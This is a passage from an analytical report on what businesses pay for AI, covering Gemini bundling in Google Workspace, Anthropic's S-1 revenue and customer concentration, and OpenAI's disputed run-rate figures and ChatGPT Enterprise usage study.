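Firm A pays all of the extra $10, because it used to pay $8 and now pays $18. Of the $10 increase, $4 is for an assistant that Firm A values at $4 and previously did without. The other $6 is for the suite, which Firm A already bought for less than the suite was worth to it.

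Bundling works best when an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing, as with ordinary software. If the assistant instead costs $6 a month to supply to each firm, the bundle still brings in $36 but costs $12 to supply, which leaves $24. The company would earn more by offering both the suite alone at just under $14 and the bundle at $18. Firm A would take the suite and Firm B the bundle, for revenue of about $32, a cost of $6 and a profit of about $26. Once the assistant costs more than $4 to supply, giving it to Firm A costs more than Firm A would pay for it.

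### When each use costs money

As with Copilot, heavier use of Gemini raises the seller's computing costs. Google spends almost nothing on a worker who never opens Gemini, but it could spend more than the $14 subscription on one who generates videos all day. Google's computing capacity is also limited. Pichai said in July 2026 that demand for Google's models still exceeded supply, so serving Workspace users may take up capacity that Google could otherwise sell to cloud customers.

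Google keeps the single price and controls this cost by limiting use of its more expensive features. In August 2026, a Business Standard user could generate 50 short music clips a month in Vids, Google's video editor, and a user with the AI Expanded Access add-on could generate 250. Unused allowances do not roll over, and colleagues cannot share them, so a firm whose staff mostly ignore the feature may still have to buy the add-on for one heavy user.

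Google has been slow to enforce some limits. It first planned to end promotional access to Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks, on 31 March 2026. Google's help page later listed 1 July as the start of enforcement, and by August the date had moved to 1 October. Everyday features such as drafting an email in Gmail or taking notes in Meet have what Google calls "generous limits", so there is still no separate charge for using the assistant for most office work.

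### Dividing the revenue

Without a separate price, there is no single correct way to work out how much of a Workspace subscription pays for AI. Three methods give very different answers for the $14 Business Standard plan:

- The price rose by $2 when Google added Gemini, so the assistant accounts for $2.
- The old prices were $12 for the suite and $20 for the assistant. If the $14 is divided in the same proportion, the assistant accounts for $8.75.
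- Google says standard access comes at no extra cost, so the assistant accounts for nothing.

For a million users, the three methods give $24 million a year, $105 million and zero. The first counts the whole $2 increase as payment for AI. Google (2025) did give the AI features as a reason for the new prices, but some of the increase might have happened without them. Software companies raise prices for other reasons too. ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover* notes that Google had increased the price of its monthly plans at the start of 2024, when Gemini was still a separate purchase. The second method relies on a price that very few customers were willing to pay.

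Alphabet's accounts combine Workspace with Google's cloud computing business, so they do not show how much revenue Workspace alone brings in. The combined business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Haranas reports that the cloud platform accounted for the "vast majority" of that, and the total also included sales of computer systems built around Google's AI chips.

### Counting the customers

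The number of customers is just as uncertain. Google gained millions of AI customers in 2025 if every business with Gemini in its plan counts, even though none of them decided to buy AI, but the change added none if only firms that pay separately for AI count.

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 4.5% of the businesses in its card and invoice data paid Google for AI in January 2026, compared with 35.9% for OpenAI and 19.5% for Anthropic. A Workspace payment looks the same whether or not staff use Gemini. If, say, 30% of the businesses had a Workspace plan with Gemini, counting them all as paying Google for AI would put Google ahead of Anthropic and not far behind OpenAI.

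Google's figure was also low because AI Expanded Access did not go on sale until February. In January, a Workspace customer that wanted more from Gemini within the suite had little to buy except the $250 add-on. The 4.5% is best understood as the share of firms with an identifiable AI payment to Google. It is a poor guide to how many firms use Google's AI, and it cannot show how many would have paid for Gemini if their plan had not already included it.

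### Who gained from inclusion

The favourable view is that including the assistant in the suite brought AI to firms that would not have bought it. Dischler argued that many businesses were unsure how to start with AI or struggled with the cost. For a Business Standard customer, the extra cost fell from $20 per user to $2. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the move was bold and showed that "products can evolve into features".

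Redress Compliance takes the opposite view, calling the change "a price increase disguised as a feature grant" and pointing out that firms cannot buy Business Standard or higher plans without Gemini. A firm that has no use for the assistant, or already pays for another one, still pays the higher price. Redress Compliance advises companies on negotiating with software suppliers, so it has an interest in finding fault with their terms.

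Which view fits a firm depends partly on how many add-ons it would otherwise have bought. For 100 workers on Business Standard, the increase is $200 a month, the old price of ten add-ons. A firm of that size now pays less if it had bought more than ten and more if it had bought fewer, but all 100 workers now have the assistant. Google's revenue from the plan went up if fewer than 10% of users had the add-on. Only about 1% of customers had taken up generative AI, so revenue probably rose, although Google also had to pay for the additional use.

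For firms that had bought no add-ons, the $2 was good value only if their staff went on to use Gemini.

### How much Workspace customers use Gemini

There is little public evidence on how widely Gemini is used in Workspace. Redress Compliance, a licensing adviser, found that in roughly six out of ten organisations it reviewed, fewer than half of the seats used Gemini "in a measurable way". It does not give the number of organisations, the period or the amount of use that counted, and its clients may be more likely than other firms to have licences they don't need. The finding also implies that in about four in ten organisations, at least half of the seats did use Gemini, which would be a high rate for a tool that came with the suite.

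Google gives each customer's administrators a report on Gemini use by feature, user and app, including who has reached their limits, but it has not published combined figures for all customers. In July 2026 Pichai reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app, which is also open to consumers, but gave no number for Workspace.

Even complete figures for Gemini would leave out some of the AI that people use with Workspace. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (November 2026) announced the general release of tools that connect outside AI agents to Gmail, Drive, Docs and other Workspace programs. A firm that pays another developer for an agent to work on its Google documents could have almost no activity in its report on Gemini use.

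## Anthropic's stock-market filing: revenue from heavy use by a small number of customers

Microsoft and Google sell many products besides AI, so outsiders can only estimate what businesses pay for Copilot or Gemini. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells almost only AI, and in October 2026 it published detailed accounts ahead of a planned sale of shares. About four fifths of its revenue comes from charges for use, and about three quarters of its revenue comes from roughly 11,900 customers.

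US companies file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October and includes results to the end of June. A week later the company added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

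### Revenue to September 2026

Anthropic's recognised revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion. The quarterly figures below come from Sacra and Rijo, except the figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, which is the year's total minus its first nine months.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
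|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | Not known |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's sales grew so fast that its "annual revenue" depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic recognised $35.3 billion over the 12 months to September, but third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. Sacra estimates run-rate revenue of $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic has not yet filled in its own October run-rate figure in the amended filing.

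Microsoft's 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at list price. Anthropic's revenue was well above that in the third quarter alone, although some of it came from people who use Claude outside work.

### Payment by use and payment by subscription

Consumption billing brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. This split may not match the split between business and consumer spending, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, roughly equates the two for the first half of the year by attributing $13.1 billion to "enterprise customers paying consumption-based fees rather than individual subscriptions".

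The split is between subscriptions and payment by use, and businesses and individuals both pay in both ways. Businesses can subscribe to the Team plan, which costs between $20 and $125 per seat per month, depending on the allowance and the billing period. Individuals pay by use when they write a program that calls the API, or when they use up a personal plan's allowance and pay for more.

A firm on the enterprise plan pays both a fee per seat and a charge for usage. With 50 seats at $20 and $9,000 of usage, it would pay $10,000 a month, $1,000 of which would presumably count as subscription revenue and the rest as consumption revenue.

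Before the filing was public, Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that enterprises accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. He was describing who paid, and the similarity between his figure and the 79% consumption share is not evidence that the two groups are the same.

### How concentrated the revenue is

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to 30 September 2026. Sacra puts their total at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the period, and the number of smaller customers at about 40 million.

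| Revenue from the customer over 12 months | Customers | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion | $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | 40 million | $9.2 billion | $230 |

The larger customers are about 0.03% of the total.

Most of them spend far less than $2.2 million, however. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 had passed $1 million, including about 250 that had passed $10 million. That leaves around 10,000, or five in six, between $100,000 and $1 million. Those 10,000 customers cannot have spent more than $10 billion between them, so on these figures the 1,900 above them must have supplied at least $16.1 billion, or 46% of Anthropic's revenue.

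The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They paid roughly $8.3 billion in total (an average of $1.7 billion each), nearly as much as the 40 million smaller customers paid in a full year. Excluding those five lowers the average for large customers from $2.2 million to at most $1.5 million.

Anthropic's biggest customers now account for a smaller share of its revenue. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The top five supplied 21% in the third quarter, which implies that they supplied about 29% in the first half.

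Anthropic's dependence on a few customers has grown a great deal in dollar terms. The two customers from 2025 each paid about $550 million, a third of what the top five averaged over nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors to expect a significant portion of its revenue to come from a limited number of customers "for the foreseeable future".

Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest US companies by revenue) pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. That is about 250 companies, or 2% of the 11,900. The rest must be smaller American firms, foreign firms and other organisations, unless Anthropic counts some big companies more than once.

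### Who counts as a customer

Sacra does not define a customer, so a group with ten subsidiaries might count as one customer or ten. The count of large accounts therefore only approximates the number of firms, though the amount of money is unaffected.

The 40 million smaller customers include both people and firms, which makes business spending hard to separate from personal spending. They pay an average of $230 a year, close to the $240 cost of Claude Pro, a personal plan at $20 a month. The match is partly a coincidence, because many of them will have joined during the year and others pay much more. The price of a plan also doesn't show how it is used, since a designer who uses Pro for client work pays the same as someone who uses it to plan holidays.

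A larger bill does not show that the customer is a business, either. Five people in a small firm with Team seats on annual billing cost their employer $1,200 a year, while one enthusiast on the most expensive personal plan pays $2,400. Some personal plans will belong to workers, only some of whom claim the cost back from an employer.

The smaller customers must also account for some of the consumption revenue. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion over nine months. If they made up the same 21% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, the total for 12 months was about $7.3 billion. The smaller customers paid $9.2 billion over those 12 months. Even if they had bought every subscription, they would have spent about $1.9 billion on consumption. Since large firms buy seats too, the real amount was higher. Kahn describes the consumption revenue as enterprise spending, but at least $1.9 billion or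 so of it was not, unless small firms and sole traders count as enterprises.

Hardly anyone spends $100,000 a year on Claude for private purposes, so businesses and other organisations probably supplied at least 74% of revenue, plus an unknown part of the remaining 26%.

Some of the heavy use breaks Anthropic's rules. The company estimates that customers who were breaking them accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A firm doing this pays Anthropic a lot, but only until Anthropic closes its account.

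### Net revenue retention of 900%

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of approximately 900% at the end of September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

The whole company's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year before. If the 900% figure compares the same two quarters and includes every customer, existing customers accounted for $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion, and customers who arrived during the year accounted for the other $4.5 billion. The split would be different if the figure covered other months or only business accounts, and Sacra doesn't explain how it was calculated.

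Consumption billing makes a figure like this possible. A firm that has bought a seat for each of its 1,000 engineers has no use for nine times as many. But if the firm pays by the token, its spending can grow without a new contract as the same engineers run longer tasks, and more of them at once.

Anthropic's growth was not limited to a few very large customers, though these could produce a high retention figure on their own. Rolfes told Morningstar that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million on an annualised basis in April. The September count was more than 1,900, even though it used a stricter test based on revenue over the previous 12 months. A customer that started paying $90,000 a month in April would have met the annualised test at once, but would have paid only $540,000 by the end of September.

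Anthropic's revenue is very unlikely to grow 900% for a second year. Customers would have to spend more than $150 billion in the third quarter of 2027, and Anthropic expects growth to slow.

### Sales through cloud providers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers that resell its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the shares for 2023 and 2026, and McEachran gives the 2025 share. The amounts are calculated from the revenue figures.

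| Period | Share of revenue through cloud providers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | $4.5 million |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | $7.8 billion |

McEachran says the 48% covers the nine months to September. Fried and EconoTimes both say it covers the first half of the year, which is more likely because the accounts in the October filing stopped at the end of June.

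Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for these sales. They also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, for which it owes them at least $269 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A business that buys Claude through Amazon can therefore be paying Amazon both for the sale and, indirectly, for the computing capacity it supplies to Anthropic.

Anthropic does not seem to count the cloud providers as the customers in these sales. McEachran reports that the 47% came through Amazon and Google in 2025. If those two had been the customers, at least one would have supplied more than 23% of revenue, but the largest customer that year supplied 12%. So most firms that buy Claude through a cloud provider must appear in the customer counts under their own names.

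That is consistent with booking the sales gross, at the full price the buyer pays. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, written before the accounts were public, reported that Anthropic was "understood" to book some cloud sales this way, while OpenAI booked certain ones net. City AM did not say how many sales this applied to or how much the providers keep.

The effect could be fairly large. Suppose Anthropic books all its cloud sales gross and the providers keep 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Booking those sales net would then reduce cloud revenue in the first half of 2026 from $7.8 billion to $6.3 billion. Total revenue would fall by about 10%, from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion, although businesses would have paid the same amount.

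Gross revenue is closer to what buyers spent, so it is more useful than net revenue for working out who pays. It is less useful for comparing Anthropic with a developer that reports net revenue. Whichever method Anthropic uses, nearly half of what customers spend on Claude will appear in card and invoice records as payments to a cloud provider.

### Coding, and software built on Claude

Much of the heaviest use probably comes from programming and from software companies that build Claude into their own products, but how much comes from each is unclear. Sacra says customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start with a subscription and spend more as they give it more work. Sacra gives no revenue figures for coding or for sales to software companies.

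According to Anthropic's filing, employers pay on average less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who does not use it for coding (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the average is close to $75, it is about two and a half times the list price of a Copilot seat.

Even so, office work at $75 a month per user cannot explain the largest bills. At that price, a firm needs 111 users to spend $100,000 a year, which is plausible for a medium-sized company, and more than 2,400 to spend $2.2 million. The five largest customers spent an average of $1.7 billion each over nine months, which would require about 2.5 million users per customer. Deloitte, one of the biggest organisations to have offered Claude to its staff, has made it available to about 470,000 people.

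The top five must therefore be buying something else. They could be running coding agents on a vast scale, or sending Claude requests on behalf of their own customers, as the maker of a coding tool or a customer-service product does. In the second case, each counts as one customer no matter how many firms use its product. The 11,900 figure then understates how many businesses depend on Claude, and the revenue ultimately comes from a wider group of businesses than the concentration figures indicate.

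Lorica notes that customers are moving beyond the API to Anthropic's own products. This brings Anthropic closer to the people who use its models, but also into competition with software companies that buy from it. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal.

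Software companies can also spend less with Anthropic by building on a model that anyone can download. Cursor, which makes a code editor, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers like these can move work to other models without their own users having to change anything, so revenue from them may be less secure than revenue from a firm whose staff are used to Claude.

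### How far customers are committed

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. Kahn contrasts this with Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers, a large part of which it must pay regardless of how much its customers use.

Anthropic's remaining performance obligations are revenue that customers have committed to under contract but the company has not yet recognised. They rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Sales grew faster, so these commitments went from about 12 weeks of revenue at the second quarter's pace to less than 11 weeks at the third quarter's. Anthropic owes its suppliers $69.8 billion over the 12 months from the end of September, five times what its customers have promised it.

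The contracted amount is a minimum because it excludes whatever customers use beyond their commitments. An engineering team that relies on Claude every day is also unlikely to stop next month just because its contract allows it. But the figure does show that customers are contractually committed to little of the revenue.

Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower token prices to firms that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. Buyers have good reason to hesitate, because prices have been falling and another developer may have the best model for a given task in a few months.

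Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue growth from the second quarter to the third by about $600 million. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. If the estimate ignores the extra use that lower prices encourage, the cuts reduced revenue by less than $600 million.

Better models can have the same effect as a price cut. Anthropic reported in the filing that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switches must run 67% more tasks for its bill to return to the old level. Over the past year, customers have increased the number of tasks they run by far more than that, but they may not keep finding enough additional work.

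Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter mainly to competition. He writes that many users disliked several releases of Opus, that customers were concerned about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that business use dips in the summer.

Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Sacra's estimates do not yet show a pickup. Estimated run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in about three months.

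### Customers' attempts to limit their spending

Complaints about the cost of AI were already common when Anthropic began preparing to sell shares. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published on 2 June, said corporate America was entering a phase of "sticker shock". It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after firms invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that concern over costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

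The unnamed firm in IDC's article had spent its AI budget for the year by April. A firm in that position can cap each engineer's monthly spending, send simple tasks to a cheaper model, or stop buying until the next budget. All three reduce Anthropic's revenue while the firm remains a customer, so a count of paying firms would not show the drop.

None of this measures cuts in spending on Anthropic. The Bain survey was about AI in general, and Altman runs a competitor. Anthropic's accounts show that revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter after those complaints appeared, and that at the end of that quarter customers from a year earlier were still spending nine times as much as they had then. Spending limits, the price cuts and the competition may have slowed the growth, but firms that were spending more outweighed those imposing limits.

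Anthropic's filing contains two figures that could answer worries about cost. The company reported the 40% fall in the cost of a task, and said that its large Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst quoted by Fried, took the filing as a sign that "we are so early".

The 0.1% is less reassuring to the manager who has to pay it. For a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, it could mean a bill of up to $20 million, paid by an engineering or IT department whose budget is a small part of the $20 billion. Comparing the bill with total expenses makes sense if Claude is replacing other costs across the company, such as wages or outside services. But a department that sees only its own token bill has good reason to set a limit, even if the company as a whole would gain from spending more.

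## OpenAI: revenue reports and the records of ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gets about half of its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. It is private and has put off its stock-market listing until 2027, so it has not published accounts like Anthropic's. Most of what outsiders know about its sales comes from journalists who spoke to its investors or saw documents it had given them. The evidence on how organisations use ChatGPT is better, because in August 2026 OpenAI released a study of the usage records of customers that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for workplaces.

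### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion, up 18% on the first. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $5.7 billion, and the nine-month total about $22.4 billion.

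Bloomberg credited the faster growth to new models, AI agents and "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in the second quarter.

### From consumers to businesses

Businesses supplied roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue when Sarah Friar became its chief financial officer in 2024, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI's "Spud" Targets Enterprise as CFO Friar Reports 40% Revenue Shift*. Their share had doubled to about 40% by the start of 2026. "We entered the year at 60-40," with consumers the larger group, Friar told shareholders in August, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

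In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said businesses provided more than 40% of revenue and that she expected their share to match consumers' by the end of the year (Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (2026)). On 14 August, months before the end of the year, CNBC reported that Friar had told shareholders most revenue already came from enterprise customers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

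CNBC had also seen a presentation with growth rates for July. According to IT之家's summary, consumer revenue rose 20% that month and business revenue rose 32%. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* summarises a later CNBC report, which gives the same 32% for business but applies the 20% to OpenAI's total run-rate revenue. Business revenue grew faster than consumer revenue in both versions, but if the 20% is for the total and businesses supplied 45% of revenue in June, consumer revenue grew by only about 10%.

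In November, Friar described the split as half and half. She said business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third and consumer revenue had grown 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Those growth rates and the two quarterly totals are enough to estimate the revenue from each group.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Growth |
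|---|---|---|---|
| Business | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion | 100% |
| Consumer | $4.25 billion | $5.1 billion | 20% |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | 49% |

The estimate matches Friar's half-and-half split for the third quarter. It is also consistent with her statement in August that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, since the quarter includes July, when consumers may still have been paying more.

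The second-quarter figures fit less well, because they put the business share of revenue at 37%, and Dresser had said in April that it was above 40%. Rounding could explain the difference. If Friar described 90% growth in business revenue as doubling, the share was 42% in the second quarter and 53% in the third. Around April, OpenAI also stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which would have reduced business revenue if OpenAI had counted that money as business revenue.

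Businesses therefore paid OpenAI about $5 billion in the third quarter, presumably not counting personal subscriptions that people use for work. Microsoft's 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter at list price. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion, but that includes consumers' spending, which its accounts do not report separately.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Two news reports in autumn 2026 gave figures for OpenAI's run-rate revenue that were about $20 billion apart. On 29 September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September. The second report contributed to a 1.25% fall in the Nasdaq index, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

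The difference came mainly from how sales through partners were counted. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the $70 billion figure attempted to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Anthropic can record the full value of cloud sales as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

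An earlier figure had a similar problem. In August, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was more than $40 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays The Information's later finding that this included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. 鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, gives the corrected figure from OpenAI's investor documents as about $30 billion at the end of July.

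| Date of report | Run-rate revenue | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $40 billion | Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received |
| 29 September | Nearly $70 billion | Partner sales, adjusted to match Anthropic's method |
| 8 October, for the end of July | About $30 billion | OpenAI's own revenue |
| 8 October, for the end of September | Nearly $50 billion | OpenAI's own revenue |

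News outlets disagree about where the $70 billion figure came from. According to Dina's account, Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at an event, while CNN cited a source who said it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor, who estimated it after Friar said run-rate revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

Based on The Information's version, the investor may have reached the figure by raising $40 billion by 70%, which gives $68 billion. That calculation would have started from a total that already included the old Azure revenue. It would also have counted some growth twice, because the $40 billion was a figure for August and the 70% growth was measured from June. This is only a guess at the investor's method, but it would explain how a correct growth rate led to a figure that was $20 billion too high.

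In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected its run-rate revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of 2026. The September report gave the same figure for a different date, apparently based on a different method.

#### Checking the figures against the quarter's revenue

Even the lower run-rate, $50 billion a year, works out to $12.5 billion a quarter, well above the $10 billion OpenAI took in. One would expect this gap if sales rose quickly during the quarter. At the end-of-July pace of $30 billion a year, July's revenue was $2.5 billion. At the end-of-September pace of $50 billion, September's was $4.2 billion. If August's was halfway between them, at $3.3 billion, the three months add up to $10 billion.

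The higher pair of run-rates, $40 billion for July and $70 billion for September, is also inconsistent with OpenAI's reported revenue. It would imply about $13.8 billion for the quarter, 38% more than the company reported.

Some of the published growth rates are harder to reconcile. Friar's figure of 70% growth since June implies a run-rate of about $29 billion at the end of that month. Growth of 20% in July would have raised it to about $35 billion, not $30 billion. The sources may have rounded their numbers or used different methods, which is a good reason to prefer the quarterly revenue.

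Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17.0 billion, 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. Much of that lead may come from the difference in accounting. The September estimate raised OpenAI's run-rate by 40%, from $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same adjustment applied to the quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be $14 billion and Anthropic's lead would be about 21%. This calculation is very rough because there are doubts about how the investor reached $70 billion.

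Comparing run-rates would have been even more misleading. Mills's article put OpenAI's at $70 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, but Anthropic's figure was for July, and OpenAI's included two more months of growth. A reader who overlooked the difference in dates would have concluded that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

#### Purchases that go to Microsoft

The gap between the two methods also indicates how much businesses spend on OpenAI's models through other companies. These partners must keep much more than a small commission on at least some sales. If they kept 20% of each sale, a gap of $20 billion would require $100 billion of partner sales, more than the whole $70 billion.

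Azure is the likely explanation, since OpenAI no longer receives a share when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models there. If the $20 billion is roughly right and consists mainly of those sales, Azure customers spend about $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models without adding to OpenAI's revenue. These purchases are direct in that the customer chooses the model by name, but Microsoft gets the money.

OpenAI wants more sales through cloud providers. In November, Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back, that Anthropic had shown her how powerful cloud distribution could be, and that she expected cloud sales to drive growth in 2027. As those sales grow, a smaller share of the spending on OpenAI's models will appear on invoices from OpenAI.

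### Business plans and paying users

Businesses can buy ChatGPT as a workspace for their staff or pay for the API and build OpenAI's models into their own software. The workplace plans include ChatGPT Enterprise, which a firm's administrators control centrally, and ChatGPT Business. Enterprise increasingly comes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also sells Dots, a platform for AI agents. Friar attributed the growth in business revenue to coding, cybersecurity and Dots.

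OpenAI had 9 million paying business users in February 2026, up from 5 million the previous August, according to Shopifreaks. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had announced 15 million paid Copilot seats and Alphabet had announced more than 8 million for Gemini Enterprise. OpenAI's total has probably risen a good deal since February. Friar said that revenue from products for small and medium-sized firms grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

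The February count allows a rough estimate of revenue per user. Businesses supplied at least 40% of first-quarter revenue, or about $2.3 billion. Divided among 9 million users, that is about $84 a month each, nearly three times Copilot's list price. But the $2.3 billion also includes API sales, which don't depend on the number of ChatGPT users, so the average workspace user brought in less than $84, and the figure is not the price of any plan.

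### The ChatGPT Enterprise study

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on who uses ChatGPT at work. It covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026, and links each organisation's account records to data on its workers, their tasks and, for some public companies, its finances.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the findings. Three of the five authors work there, and the other two, professors at Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, contributed as paid contractors. The study is a working paper based on private records that outside researchers cannot check.

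Chatterji and colleagues used four samples, because OpenAI does not hold the same information about every customer.

| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT Enterprise use | Not disclosed | Weekly messages, active users and output tokens |
| Organisations with known industries and some job titles | 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages | Use by type of worker, six months after adoption |
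| Organisations with classified messages | 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | Use by task, six months after adoption |
| US public companies | 417 adopters, 11,784 non-adopters | Company size and finances |

An organisation enters the first sample in the week it adopts the product. The researchers counted weeks in which nobody used it as zero, so an active account that staff don't use lowers the averages. Software sorted the messages into 60 kinds of task, and no researcher read them. The third sample is smaller than the second because this software was available only from 30 October 2025.

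All four samples cover only ChatGPT Enterprise, so they leave out the API, personal accounts, OpenAI's other plans and all rival products. An employer that spends heavily on the API but has few Enterprise seats would appear in the data as a light user.

### How fast use grew

ChatGPT Enterprise customers' output tokens increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025, they increased nearly fourfold. For every 100 output tokens in June, March therefore had about 300 more from these organisations and 300 from those that had joined since, so each group accounted for about half of the increase.

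Use began growing faster in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If growth had depended only on staff gradually learning what ChatGPT could do, each group would have sped up at a different time, depending on when it adopted the product. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affecting all the customers at once caused the change. They do not identify the cause, but new models or features would fit the pattern.

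Output tokens measure how much text the models produce, which may not match how much useful work people get from them. The count rises if ChatGPT writes longer answers, even if staff ask the same number of questions. The count also doesn't measure spending, since a customer that pays a fixed fee per seat can use more tokens without paying more. Most of the increase came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than from Codex, which can work through long tasks by itself.

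### Which companies adopted it

Public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that did not. The table compares the median company in each group, using 2024 figures.

| Median company | Adopters | Non-adopters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 10.9 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 6.9 |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million | 6.6 |
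| Property, plant and equipment | $271 million | $44 million | 6.2 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 15.8 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million | 11.4 |

The adopters were also more valuable for their size than the non-adopters. Their median market value was nearly 16 times as high, while their median headcount was only seven times as high.

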